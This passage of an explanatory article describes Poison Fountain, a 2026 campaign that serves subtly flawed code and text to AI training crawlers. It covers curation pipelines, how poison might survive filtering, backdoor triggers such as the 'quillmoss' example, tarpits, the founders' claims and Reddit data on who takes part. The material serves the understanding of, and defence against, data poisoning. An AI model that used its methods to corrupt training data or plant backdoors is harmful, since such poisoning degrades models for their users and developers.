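# Poison Fountain, the 2026 campaign to poison AI training data with flawed code

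## How web pages become training data, and what it means to poison them

Poison Fountain is an anonymous campaign that tries to damage AI models by feeding them bad data. It runs a web service that produces an endless supply of plausible but wrong code and text. It asks website owners to pass this material to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. The Register and then Futurism reported on the campaign in January 2026. Its founders say they work in the AI industry and regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity.

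Whether such a plan can work depends on what happens to a web page before a model is trained on it. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. No developer could commission that much writing, so most of it comes from the web. A page has to get through half a dozen steps to become training data, and most pages drop out.

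### From the website to the archive

A crawler is a program that automatically fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. Search engines have long used crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies now use them to gather training data. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the security firm HUMAN Security showing that training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven web traffic. Their share is shrinking as more AI agents browse on users' behalf.

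Many crawlers give a name with each request, so a server can treat them differently from human readers. Poison Fountain relies on this. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online opposition to AI and the tools opponents have made, site owners configure their servers to forward a crawler's requests to the campaign's service, which generates a new page of text or code each time.

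Owners who only want to ask crawlers to stay away can use an older tool, a file called robots.txt at the top level of a site that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. The software engineer Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994, and it became a formal internet standard in 2022. *RFC 9309*, the text of that standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler can ignore the file and request the page anyway, so an owner who wants to keep crawlers out needs a password or a block at the server. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers, according to Zhang and colleagues.

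TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reported a figure of 30% from the same firm for the fourth quarter. TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its totals also include bots that fetch a page because a user has just asked a question. OpenAI and Perplexity say robots.txt may not apply to such visits, and Google's documentation says something similar, while Anthropic says all its bots respect the file, as PPC Land reported. The rise is therefore weak evidence about training crawlers in particular.

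Many developers start from an archive of web pages that somebody else has crawled. The most important is Common Crawl, a public collection run by a non-profit. Common Crawl says its crawler, CCBot, respects robots.txt, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain how a site can ask the crawler to slow down. The November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages. Most of the data is page code, not prose. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists the raw page files at 82.68 tebibytes when compressed and the text extracted from them at 5.69.

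The 2.2 billion pages are only a selection of the web. Ostendorff (2026), of the Common Crawl Foundation, explains in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that the crawler sets its priorities mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how well connected a site is. To calculate a site's score, one counts the links on the shortest path to it from every other site, then adds up one divided by each count. A site scores high if it is only a few clicks away from many others. A poisoned page is therefore more likely to be crawled on a well-linked site than on an obscure one.

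Centrality is a poor predictor of quality, though. Across 5.65 million hosts, Ostendorff found a rank correlation of −0.08 between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a site and the share of its pages that passed a strict quality filter. Stricter filtering for quality happens after the crawl. Commercial crawlers may select pages differently, but AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or what they keep, so outside researchers check Common Crawl instead.

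### The curation pipeline

Developers turn a raw crawl into a training dataset with a sequence of filters called the curation pipeline. Software first extracts the main text from each page and discards menus, footers and advertisements. A language classifier then selects pages by language, for example keeping only those that are probably in English. The dataset paper *CuraWeb* (2026) gives figures for the next steps, based on twelve years of Common Crawl. Removing exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, presumably in large part because successive crawls fetch the same pages. A blocklist of spam and adult sites then reduced the total to 39.1 billion.

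A program can easily remove exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each document and discarding repeats. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, so most pipelines also look for near-duplicates, which are documents that share most of their wording. Neither method is very effective against a service that writes new text for every request.

Quality filters make the remaining cuts, some of them by fixed rules. The pipeline behind C4, an early Google dataset, drops lines that lack closing punctuation, and a rule from DeepMind's work on its Gopher model rejects documents in which too few words contain a letter. Other filters are classifiers, small models trained to score a page by how closely it resembles examples of good text. Ostendorff defines quality in this context narrowly, as a page's predicted usefulness for pretraining, which itself stands in for performance on benchmarks.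 Nobody checks at this stage whether the page is true or whether a program on it works. Apart from blocklists, the usual filters also don't take into account which site a page came from.

Pipelines differ in which steps they use and in what order. Zhang and colleagues reproduced four public pipelines: those for C4, the newer web datasets FineWeb and DCLM-baseline, and the code model StarCoder2.

| Pipeline | Material | Steps, in order |
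|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Web pages | Filter on web addresses; text extraction; language; rules on repetition and quality; near-duplicate removal |
| C4 | Web pages | Text of the full page; language; rules on single lines; blocked-word list; duplicate removal |
| DCLM-baseline | Web pages | Text extraction; quality rules; duplicate removal; learned quality classifier |
| StarCoder2 | Files from code repositories | Removal of near-duplicates, automatically generated files, files with overlong lines or too few letters and digits, and markup |

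The last row matters for Poison Fountain because much of what it serves is code. Developers usually build code datasets from public repositories, the shared project folders on sites such as GitHub, rather than ordinary web pages. Flawed code on a web page can still enter a model as web text, as tutorials and manuals do, but it would get into a dedicated code dataset only if someone first uploaded it to a public repository. Zhang and colleagues mention a separate tool, Slopinator, that automates such uploads.

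### Pretraining and post-training

Few developers publish every step of how they build a model. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo series, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one case from start to finish. The team began with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents. After filtering and removing duplicates, they sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 grades of quality, then sampled from the 480 groups at different rates. In their example curve, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. A poisoned page would therefore be dropped if it scored low, but could appear several times in the training data if it scored very high.

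Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict all this text and code. Olmo 3's initial pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues then trained it on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Other AI models had written much of this material. These two stages, plus a short one for handling long documents, took about 47 days for the larger model.

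Post-training, which took about nine more, works on a smaller scale and with more control. The model first imitates worked examples of good answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally attempts tasks for which it receives a reward when the result is right. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result. Because crawled pages enter mainly through pretraining, a developer can use these later stages to correct bad habits, and code that fails its tests receives no reward. The leading commercial models go through the same broad stages, but their developers do not disclose the proportions or the filters.

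### Targeted and untargeted poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately placing bad examples in the data a model learns from. Accidental errors on the web don't count as poisoning. Poisoners have different goals, and the goal affects how much poisoned data they need.

Targeted poisoning teaches a model one chosen behaviour. Suppose somebody publishes a few hundred pages in which the made-up word "quillmoss" always comes just before a string of random letters. A model trained on these pages may produce gibberish when a user types "quillmoss" but write normally otherwise. A hidden behaviour like this, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is called a backdoor.

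Untargeted poisoning aims to make a model worse in general. Suppose somebody publishes a hundred thousand short programs, each with a different mistake, such as giving April 31 days or losing the last item when sorting a list. The programs contain no trigger and share no pattern for a model to learn. If they have any effect, the model writes slightly worse code for everyone. Poison Fountain belongs in this class because of its stated purpose and varied errors.

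Nobody else on the web writes "quillmoss", so no clean data contradicts what a model learns about it, whereas a model that trains on a wrong calendar program also trains on a great many correct ones. The well-known finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor therefore doesn't by itself show what Poison Fountain can achieve.

### Training data and live search

People often confuse poisoning a model with misleading a chatbot through web search, which is easier. Many chatbots search the web while they answer and add the text of the pages they find to the model's input, so a false page can change the answer without changing the model. AIhub (2025) illustrates poisoning with a batch of free web pages which claim that eating lettuce cures cancer. If those pages survive curation and enter pretraining, the model may learn the claim and repeat it even when none of the pages are in its input. If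 a chatbot only finds one of them by search, the error lasts only as long as the search keeps returning that page.

A stunt from early 2026 shows how quickly a false web page can reach chatbots through search. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best technology reporters at eating hot dogs. The page ranked its author first and cited a nonexistent championship. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating its claims. Although the post's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, because a day is far too short for a page to go through crawling, processing and weeks of pretraining.

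Common Crawl's archive held 37 English-language articles from the pro-Russian Pravda propaganda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models. That may happen, but the count covers the archive before any filtering for training. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy, which now lets website owners add a line to robots.txt with separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training.

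### Earlier tools

Poison Fountain's earliest predecessors were tools for artists. Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in March 2023, makes small changes to an image that mislead a model about the artist's style. Nightshade, which the same group released in January 2024, makes a model mislearn what the picture shows. Fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the response to a prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, and people downloaded the tool 250,000 times in five days. Later studies, which Zhang and colleagues review, found that this kind of protection weakens once developers adapt their training or enlarge the image first. Website owners got the crawler tarpits Nepenthes and Iocaine in January 2025. The developer of Nepenthes had counted more than 30 million hits from Facebook's crawler and borrowed an old trick against spammers, according to Ars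 Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. Nepenthes leads a crawler into an endless maze of generated pages and can feed it random babble on the way. Tarpits waste a crawler's time. When Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into their own copy of Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses waiting when they stopped it at 1,500 requests. Tarpits have achieved little as poison. Ordinary quality filters remove nearly all of the text from both tools, and a search of two of the crawls behind FineWeb found only one Nepenthes page. Poison Fountain also answers crawlers with generated pages, but its text and code look normal.

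## What the founders say about themselves and their aims

The founders of Poison Fountain have explained themselves in two places: a short statement of purpose on the campaign's website, and an anonymous member's interview with The Register, a technology news site, which published its article on 11 January 2026. Most later coverage relies on that interview. Futurism took what it reported about the people involved from The Register's source, and SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* is a short summary of The Register's article for security professionals, so a claim that appears in all three still comes from only one person.

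### The manifesto

In their statement, the founders agree with Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence "is a threat to the human species" and say that in response they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They ask visitors to "assist the war effort" by storing the poisoned material and passing it on. On the day of The Register's article, a reader singled out that line in atomic128's thread *Poison Fountain* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

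The founders make no demands in these statements. They object to machine intelligence as such, so a company could not satisfy them by paying for its data or by obeying robots.txt. One reader in the thread took the project for a kind of copy protection, in which companies that pay for data get real data and companies that steal it get poisoned data. Another replied that the site did not read like that at all, and the site's wording supports the second reader.

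Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize, holds the view they attribute to him. According to MIT Sloan, he described AI in 2023 as a relatively imminent "existential threat" and worried that people would probably be unable to limit its development. But his remedy is different from the founders'. Fortune (2025) reported his proposal that companies give their models "maternal instincts", so that the models treat people as a mother treats her baby. That plan depends on successful training, which the founders want to disrupt. They cite Hinton only for his view of the threat, and there is no sign that he supports the campaign.

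The campaign also aims to serve crawlers one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. At that rate, it would serve more text in about a month than an entire Common Crawl release contains. Reaching the target would not show that any poison had entered training data, because a crawler's owner can discard everything it fetches.

### Who the founders say they are

The Register's source claimed to work for a large US technology company and described a group of five. Futurism reported more broadly that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The source also promised cryptographic proof to support the group's account of itself. Eleven months later, no proof appears to be public. Zhang and colleagues, who collected the posts in the campaign's Reddit community up to 15 June 2026, mention neither a proof nor any claim to insider status. They were studying hostility and anti-AI tools,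 so the omission is only weak evidence.

A digital signature shows only that whoever holds a particular secret key approved a message. Five signatures from five keys would not prove that there are five people, since one person can create five keys in a minute. To show that a signer works at an AI company, the key or the message needs some link to that company. An email from a work account could provide one, because company mail servers usually sign what they send, and cryptographers have methods for proving that someone holds such an email without revealing the address. An anonymous employee could therefore prove the claim in principle, but has good reason not to try, because doing so would leave a trace on the employer's mail server.

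Zhang and colleagues describe a smaller operation than the press does. They report that a single developer runs the service, created the subreddit and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Authorship is known for 291 of the subreddit's posts, and the same developer wrote 53.6% of those, along with 22.9% of its 3,182 comments. The researchers conclude that poisoning on the anti-AI side depends on a few developers, while most participants promote, discuss or question the work.

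This does not refute the claim about five insiders. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers count each Reddit account as one author, but several people can share an account or let one colleague post for them. No one tested how many people write the software, either. But the public activity is what one would expect from one energetic person, and the only evidence for the other four is an anonymous source's claim. It is reasonable to treat both the group of five and their claimed jobs at AI companies as possible but unconfirmed.

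One Hacker News reader thought the project made little sense unless its founders were out of touch with current practice or were secretly crowdsourcing training data. Another noted that industry veterans often hold shares in their employers and might gain if poisoning the web hindered newcomers. Nobody offered evidence for either theory. Both are possible only because the founders are anonymous, but real employees sabotaging their employers' products would also be expected to stay anonymous.

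Most of the founders' case does not depend on whether they are AI insiders. The research that inspired them is public, and anyone can collect the service's output and examine it. The exception is the source's warning, quoted by Futurism, that things are "escalating" without most of the public knowing it. Only someone with inside knowledge could know that. Futurism's account gives no particulars, so the warning rests entirely on the source's insider status, which nobody has confirmed.

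The project's starting date is uncertain. Futurism wrote on 12 January 2026 that the project had launched the week before, while Zhang and colleagues date the tool's release to December 2025. Both could be right if the service went online in December and the founders announced it in January, but neither source says so. The subreddit followed in February.

### The theory of change

The following is a rough outline of the founders' plan, pieced together from the website and the interview because they have not set it out as a formal argument.

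| Step | Kind of claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence threatens humanity | Forecast | Nothing conclusive in advance |
| Regulation will not stop it, because the technology has spread worldwide and AI companies lobby | Part fact, part forecast | The spread and the lobbying are matters of record; the failure of future laws is not |
| A small amount of bad data does great harm to a model | Factual | Training the same model with and without such data |
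| Many websites can feed the material to crawlers, and enough of it will survive filtering | Factual | Counting sites, searching crawls and running the material through filters |
| Models become worse, or cost more to build | Factual | Performance of the affected models; developers' spending on data, which is mostly secret |
| Worse or costlier models leave humanity safer | Forecast, and mostly unstated | Nothing conclusive in advance |

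The second step is hard to reconcile with the rest. The source told The Register that nobody can stop the technology "now that it is disseminated worldwide", and concluded that only weapons were left. But if the technology has spread too far for a law to recall it, poison cannot recall it either. Nothing on the web today can change a model that people have already downloaded. Developers also keep old crawls, and every Common Crawl release from before the campaign is free of its output. Regulators could slow the next generation of models without recalling anything, because training a leading model takes large data centres that few companies own.

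The argument is stronger when limited to new models. As a Hacker News reader pointed out, developers who want a model to know about recent events and software have to keep training on recent data, which could be poisoned. The campaign cannot undo what existing models can already do, but it could make each update worse or more expensive.

The founders cite published research to support their claim that a small amount of bad data has a large effect. They rely in particular on the 250-document study by UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. One reader in the thread pointed out that the poisoned documents in that study planted a backdoor, and said it was not obvious what measurable goal an ever-changing stream of errors could achieve.

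The founders need many website owners to take part, so they have to publish the source of the poison, and AI companies can find it too. Several readers predicted that the companies would filter it out. One reply was that the text is different every time, so a filter cannot look for fixed phrases. That is correct, but a company can request thousands of samples and use them to train a detector. Whether a detector could tell the samples from genuine text and code depends on how subtle the errors are.

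Another reader defended the campaign by saying that "Any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve," meaning that a filter strict enough to catch all the poison would also reject too much good data. Suppose one document in 10,000 is poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poison while wrongly rejecting 1% of the good documents. Out of a million documents, it removes 99 of the 100 poisoned ones and 9,999 good ones. About 99% of what it removes is harmless, but the developer loses only 1% of the good material, and ordinary curation pipelines discard far more than that. The loss would be serious only if the false alarms fell mainly on something scarce, such as documentation for a new programming language.

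The fifth step combines two outcomes, damaging models and raising developers' costs, and the first is much harder to achieve. The source told The Register that poisoning attacks "compromise the cognitive integrity of the model". For that to happen, poison must get through the filters, change what the model learns and survive post-training, all without the developer noticing. A developer who does notice can go back to an earlier version of the dataset, as one reader suggested. Costs rise as soon as a company hires one more engineer to deal with poisoned pages. Even readers who thought the project was silly conceded that it might make data curation more expensive.

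Some opponents of AI would settle for a delay. One commenter argued that if AI is worse for a while, people gain time for "a real action". Much then depends on the length of the delay, which neither the founders nor their defenders in the thread estimated. The extra cost could also favor large companies, which can afford to clean their data more easily than small ones. The founders do not mention this side effect, but one reader asked whether the project would cement the existing oligopoly.

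A model that writes slightly worse code is not obviously less dangerous than one that writes good code, and another reader feared that the campaign would only make models unstable and unsafe. The founders' reasoning makes the most sense if they assume that the danger comes from capability itself, so that anything that limits capability makes people safer.

### Are models already getting worse?

Reports on the campaign often also mention the claim that AI models are already in decline because they learn from text written by other AI models, a process researchers call model collapse. In a sentence quoted by a Hacker News reader, The Register describes models as caught in an "error-magnifying doom-loop". This appears to be the news site's own background rather than something the founders said, although SC Media's summary does not separate it from the proponents' arguments.

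The mechanism is real. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve with the same average and variance (a measure of spread). They then draw 100 new heights from the curve instead of measuring real people, fit another curve to those, and keep repeating this. A sample tends to have slightly less spread than the curve it came from, so on average each round keeps only 99% of the variance. After 100 rounds, about 37% remains (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and very tall and very short people have almost vanished. A language model that learns only from an earlier model's output can lose rare words, facts and styles in a similar way.

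In the same example, the spread does not keep shrinking if every round includes enough new measurements of real people. Critics on Hacker News made essentially the same point. One wrote that the collapse story "assumes zero agency on the part of the researchers". Another described how large labs test which data improves a model and train small models to predict this in advance. These commenters did not say how they knew, but the published account of Olmo 3 describes the same kind of selection.

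Data selection can fail. A defender of the campaign pointed out that developers had left images of child sexual abuse in training sets, which suggests that they had not checked the data carefully. Another reader thought that model collapse was still a real hazard, and that professionals knew how to avoid it but hobbyists who adapt image models at home still ran into it.

The claim was wrong about the leading models when The Register published it. Readers replied that the models they were using that week, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, were clearly better than earlier ones at programming and handling images. Both companies have since released stronger models. By the time the claim appeared, AI-written text had been spreading across the web for three years, and developers had coped with it. But Poison Fountain's material is deliberately wrong, so its effect needs to be tested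 separately.

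## How the campaign spread and who takes part

Most people who heard of Poison Fountain in its first months did so in two waves, in January and April 2026. By April, supporters were giving different reasons for the campaign than its founders had.

### From January to April

The campaign first spread on 11 and 12 January through an article in The Register, a Hacker News thread started by atomic128, and a Futurism report that presented the project as an option for people who find calls to blow up data centers too extreme. The subreddit r/PoisonFountain started in February, so news articles that mention a poisoning subreddit founded in January refer to a different community, r/poisonai.

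The second wave began with "AI Resistance is Growing", a blog post by a web developer named Stephanie. She wrote that she was tired of thinking about AI but took hope from how many people loathe and resist it. Her first example of resistance was r/PoisonFountain. She repeated the founders' claim to be AI insiders and their goal of serving one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, and noted that the code on the service's pages looks correct at first glance.

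On 20 April, speckx shared the post on Hacker News (*AI Resistance*, 2026). A day later, AI Minor News Flash's short digest *Feed the AI Some Poison!” The Organized Resistance Movement ‘r/PoisonFountain’ is Growing* (2026) described the movement as site operators' retaliation against companies that ignore robots.txt and overload small websites. The Japanese news site Gigazine published an article on 22 April that also covered the attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Stephanie's call for resistance to stay peaceful.

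The founders' statement of purpose is about a threat to the human species and includes neither the digest's grievance nor Stephanie's dislike of slop. A website owner can be angry about crawlers without believing in that threat. The change in motive probably helped the campaign, since far more people have trouble with bots on their websites than worry seriously about machine intelligence. It also means that the number of participants is a poor measure of how many people share the founders' fears.

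Commenters in the April thread argued about whether opponents of AI fear superintelligence. One wrote that most don't, because that fear requires believing the industry's account of how powerful its products are. This commenter thought they worry more about employers replacing workers with a cheaper and worse machine. Others objected that opponents of AI hold many different beliefs and that some have serious arguments about extinction. Nobody cited a survey, but another commenter pointed out that Stephanie's post, at least, did not come from someone who expects AI to end the world.

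The same readers doubted that the movement was as large as it looked from inside. One thought Stephanie had been too impressed by a small group of very committed people, and said that smartphones, the internet and television also have lasting communities of opponents. This reader did not sympathize with the cause but wanted the attacks to continue, because reliable poisoning would be an interesting computer science problem.

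Much of the technical argument was about how long a public poison could keep working. One commenter thought it would fail as soon as companies had trained a detector on it. Another replied that companies also need a reason to remove it. If people poisoned everything a model learns about finishing the game *Dark Souls* as fast as possible, the repair might cost the developer more than those answers are worth. The first commenter answered that poison nobody cares about doesn't matter. The point about incentives is of limited help to Poison Fountain because much of its output is code, which AI companies care about a great deal.

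Some people took part for fun. One reader recalled that Hacker News users had once invented a game called Qwitzatteracht and written comments about it to fool future models. When the reader asked ChatGPT about the name, it treated it as a misspelling of Kwisatz Haderach, a title from the novel *Dune*. This suggests the comments had not fooled the model, though a single question proves little. About a dozen others jokingly agreed that the video game *Fortnite* does not exist.

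### One terabyte a day

An ordinary rented server can deliver the campaign's target of a terabyte a day, which is about 11.6 megabytes (93 megabits) a second. Getting crawlers to request that much data is harder. If an average page is 10 kilobytes (an assumption, since page sizes vary), the service would need 100 million requests a day, or more than 1,100 a second. At that page size, even the 30 million hits from Facebook's crawler on the tarpit Nepenthes would total less than a third of one day's target.

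No traffic figure for Poison Fountain appears to be public, and the deadline is still a few weeks off, so outsiders can't tell whether the campaign is close to its target. The developer could tell, because participating websites fetch their poison from the central service, and its logs should record nearly every page served. Common Crawl captured the feed only 14 times in the first half of 2026, but that counts one crawler's visits to one address and can't be used to estimate the total.

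Even an honest announcement of success would not show how many people had joined, because one badly written crawler stuck on one busy website could account for a large part of a terabyte.

### What the Reddit data show

The best evidence about participants comes from Zhang and colleagues, who collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. The posts run from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 15 June 2026. Four of the communities are for discussing AI in general, 15 for opposing it, four for defending it and two for arguing about it.

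To find posts about resisting AI, the researchers first searched all of these for the names of 46 known tools and actions, which left 23,913 candidates. They then used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to classify each candidate, and it classified 3,312 as describing an anti-AI action. Human coders' labels for a sample of 378 candidates closely matched the model's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

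The 3,312 "actions" are posts that proposed, shared or announced a concrete tool or step, asked how to use one, or discussed one in some depth. Many of the people who wrote them may have done nothing beyond posting. In the anti-AI communities, 58.8% of the posts about image cloaking, data poisoning and tarpits only discussed the tools, while 30.7% urged people to use them.

Data poisoning accounted for 151 of the 3,312 posts, or 4.6%. In the 21 communities devoted to the conflict, it accounted for about 125 of 1,678, or 7.4%. The researchers classed Nightshade as image cloaking because it works by altering pictures, although its purpose is to poison image models. If every post naming Nightshade counted as poisoning, the overall share could reach 19%. A check of 2,000 posts that the name search had passed over showed that the search missed most actions involving no named tool, such as opting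 out of training. Including those would lower poisoning's share.

Poison Fountain received 64 of the 70 mentions of named tools that poison text or code, but it was still obscure compared with the artists' tools.

| Tool | What it does | Posts in the 21 communities devoted to the conflict | Posts in the 4 general communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | Alters images so that models mislearn them | 434 | 31 |
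| Glaze | Hides an artist's style from models | 415 | 31 |
| GPTZero | Detects AI-written text | 6 | 287 |
| Poison Fountain | Serves flawed text and code to crawlers | 62 | 2 |
| robots.txt | Asks crawlers to stay away | 32 | 26 |
| Miasma | Passes crawlers on to Poison Fountain | 9 | 0 |
| Nepenthes | Traps crawlers in generated pages | 7 | 1 |
| Slopinator | Uploads flawed code to public repositories | 2 | 0 |

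The table understates Poison Fountain's recent popularity because it covers years of mentions for Glaze and Nightshade but only about six months for Poison Fountain. Still, the campaign had hardly reached the general communities, where only two of more than 765,000 posts discussed it as a tool against AI.

The campaign's own subreddit had 306 threads by mid-June, compared with 47,035 posts in r/antiai, the largest anti-AI community in the study. The developer kept the campaign's subreddit supplied with news and wrote more than half of its threads. Everyone else together started only about 135, or roughly one a day. Other people took part mostly by commenting. They wrote about 2,450 comments, and a typical thread had about ten replies.

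In 39.5% of the threads, somebody claimed that the poison works, and in 16.3% somebody expressed doubt. A community built around a tool attracts people who believe in it. Across anti-AI communities generally, 46.1% of the threads announcing a new tool contained some scepticism, though announcements may attract more of it than ordinary threads.

When users made claims specific enough to test, they were closer to evenly split. The researchers read 43 such threads about tools that generate text or code. In 11, users said the output would get through the filters on training data, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. In four threads, users doubted that the output would reach a training set at all, and in one, a user claimed that it would.

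The study also gives a rough picture of the 2,464 authors, out of 175,246, who had posted about an anti-AI action. Among authors who posted about equally often and mainly in the same subreddit, those who had discussed an action had 31% lower odds of having also posted something toxic. Without that adjustment, 27.4% of them had posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all authors. But they also posted far more than most people, which gave them more chances to do so. Most of them were discussing image cloaking or AI detectors, so the result may not hold for the few who discuss poisoning.

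### Who actually runs it

A Reddit post is weak evidence that a website is serving poison. People can claim to have set it up without doing so, and anyone who has set it up has good reason to keep quiet, because a company that learns the address can exclude the site. Visiting the site can't confirm the claim either, because human readers see only its usual pages.

Zhang and colleagues looked for deployments in 465 full threads, including comments, about nine anti-AI tools. In 57 of them, somebody claimed to have deployed a tool, and about 44 of those threads were in anti-AI communities. The researchers also searched posts and comments for web addresses that might be serving the output of tarpits or poisoning services, and found 173 candidates. After removing news links, code hosts and placeholders, they had eight addresses that users had disclosed as serving generated content. Only one of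 the eight was a Poison Fountain site run independently of the developer, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

The count of one is a minimum, because the researchers looked only at Reddit and their data stop in mid-June. Programmers also talk on Hacker News, Discord and Mastodon. For instance, a reader who replied to Stephanie's post elsewhere was already running an anti-crawler program called Supercazzola on their own site and liked the look of the ones she had linked. The real number of participating websites could be a handful or several hundred, and the public record doesn't show which. It also doesn't support the idea of a mass movement of website owners.

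Other programmers have made it easier to join. Miasma, released in March 2026, is a proxy, a program that stands between a website and its visitors. It recognises crawlers and passes their requests to Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their tests of different generators because it writes no poison of its own. There is also a plugin for Discourse, the software behind many online forums. Forums could be useful hosts because they contain a lot of the ordinary human conversation that AI developers want.

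These additions could increase the number of places where a crawler meets the poison, but they all depend on the same source. A new version from the developer takes effect on every participating site at once, without any work by the sites' owners. If the developer stopped, none of those sites would have poison to serve. The owners also publish, under their own domain names, whatever an anonymous stranger's program generates that day.

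### The false report of Donald Trump's death

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Some coverage attributed this to a "poison" community on Reddit with tens of thousands of members, which is separate from Poison Fountain's own.

The false story of Trump's death began as a joke. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), one of the posts behind it gave the date of death as 7 June and the cause as a bite from the vice president, JD Vance, who had supposedly died two days earlier at the age of 205. A site called WKNA 49 then published the story as news. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes a short answer above the search results, cited that article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said somebody had "deliberately tricked"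 the feature, and corrected the answer.

AdNews says the community is called "r/poison", has 46,000 followers and was founded in January. It appears to be r/poisonai, the name a Reddit spokesperson uses in the same article. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, also uses that name and reports that Vance's death from rabies was a favourite joke there. The size and date are consistent with Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, which reports that the group has 45,000 subscribers and was created in January.

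Members of r/poisonai write their own absurd claims, such as a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup, and post them publicly on Reddit to show how easily AI systems repeat nonsense. Poison Fountain's errors, by contrast, are meant to go unnoticed. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the content is "clearly satire", a defence that would be hard to make for a subtly broken program. Some people may belong to both groups, but nobody has measured the overlap.

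We can also learn little about training from this episode, because Search Assist almost certainly found the article by live search and summarised it, as other chatbots did with the page about hot-dog-eating journalists. The false answer came with links to web pages, and no more than 18 days passed between the supposed death and the reports of 25 June. DuckDuckGo also relies on models that other companies have trained, as Dellinger notes. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, nevertheless treats the episode as a case of poisoned data.

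The affair exposes a gap in the Reddit study. The study's 25 communities don't include r/poisonai, which had far more subscribers than r/PoisonFountain had posts and comments combined. Adding it might not have changed the 4.6% much, because the researchers searched for the names of tools, which a fake headline about soup doesn't contain. But it would have changed the picture of who takes part, because many people have tried to poison AI by writing silly posts, which takes a minute and doesn't require a server.

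### Coverage since the summer

By August, journalists were writing about poisoning as a movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* groups artists who use Nightshade with people who want to flood the web with misleading text, but does not mention Poison Fountain. In October, Wilkowski (2026) doubted in *AI poisoning*, a post on a Polish blog, that such methods deserve to be called resistance. In December, Anand (2026) treated poisoning as a corporate security problem in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* and warned that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model.

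In November, Zhang and colleagues renewed attention to Poison Fountain itself with measurements rather than the founders' claims. Until then, attention to poisoning had grown at least as much because of rabies jokes, artists' tools and laboratory experiments as because of the campaign, so that growth does not show that more websites had joined.

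## What the poisoned pages contain

Poison Fountain's service generates a new document for every request, so there is no fixed set of poisoned pages to examine. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. About two-thirds contained at least one error, and nearly half of all the responses were text rather than code.

### From request to page

A participating website forwards crawlers' requests to the service and presents the documents it returns as the site's own pages. The crawler files each document under that site's address.

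Anyone can access the service without a password. It returns generated content for every address a crawler tries, including robots.txt, where a crawler would look for the service's rules. The output is plain text, without the menus and formatting codes of an ordinary web page. Of the 2,000 responses, 98.0% were unique, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the other 40 or so.

Less is known about how the service makes the documents. A reader in atomic128's Hacker News thread wrote that another language model generates them, but offered no evidence beyond the output. The service appears to start from genuine documents and damage them. Zhang and colleagues looked for material that recurred across responses and found clean text reused from its sources, such as software licences and the names of real functions. The errors tend to be small and local. In one baseball story, the Kansas City Royals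 play the "Fort Worth Astros" at Kauffman Stadium. The Royals and the stadium are real, but the Astros are from Houston. Either a language model or a much simpler program could make that kind of change.

### Code and documentation

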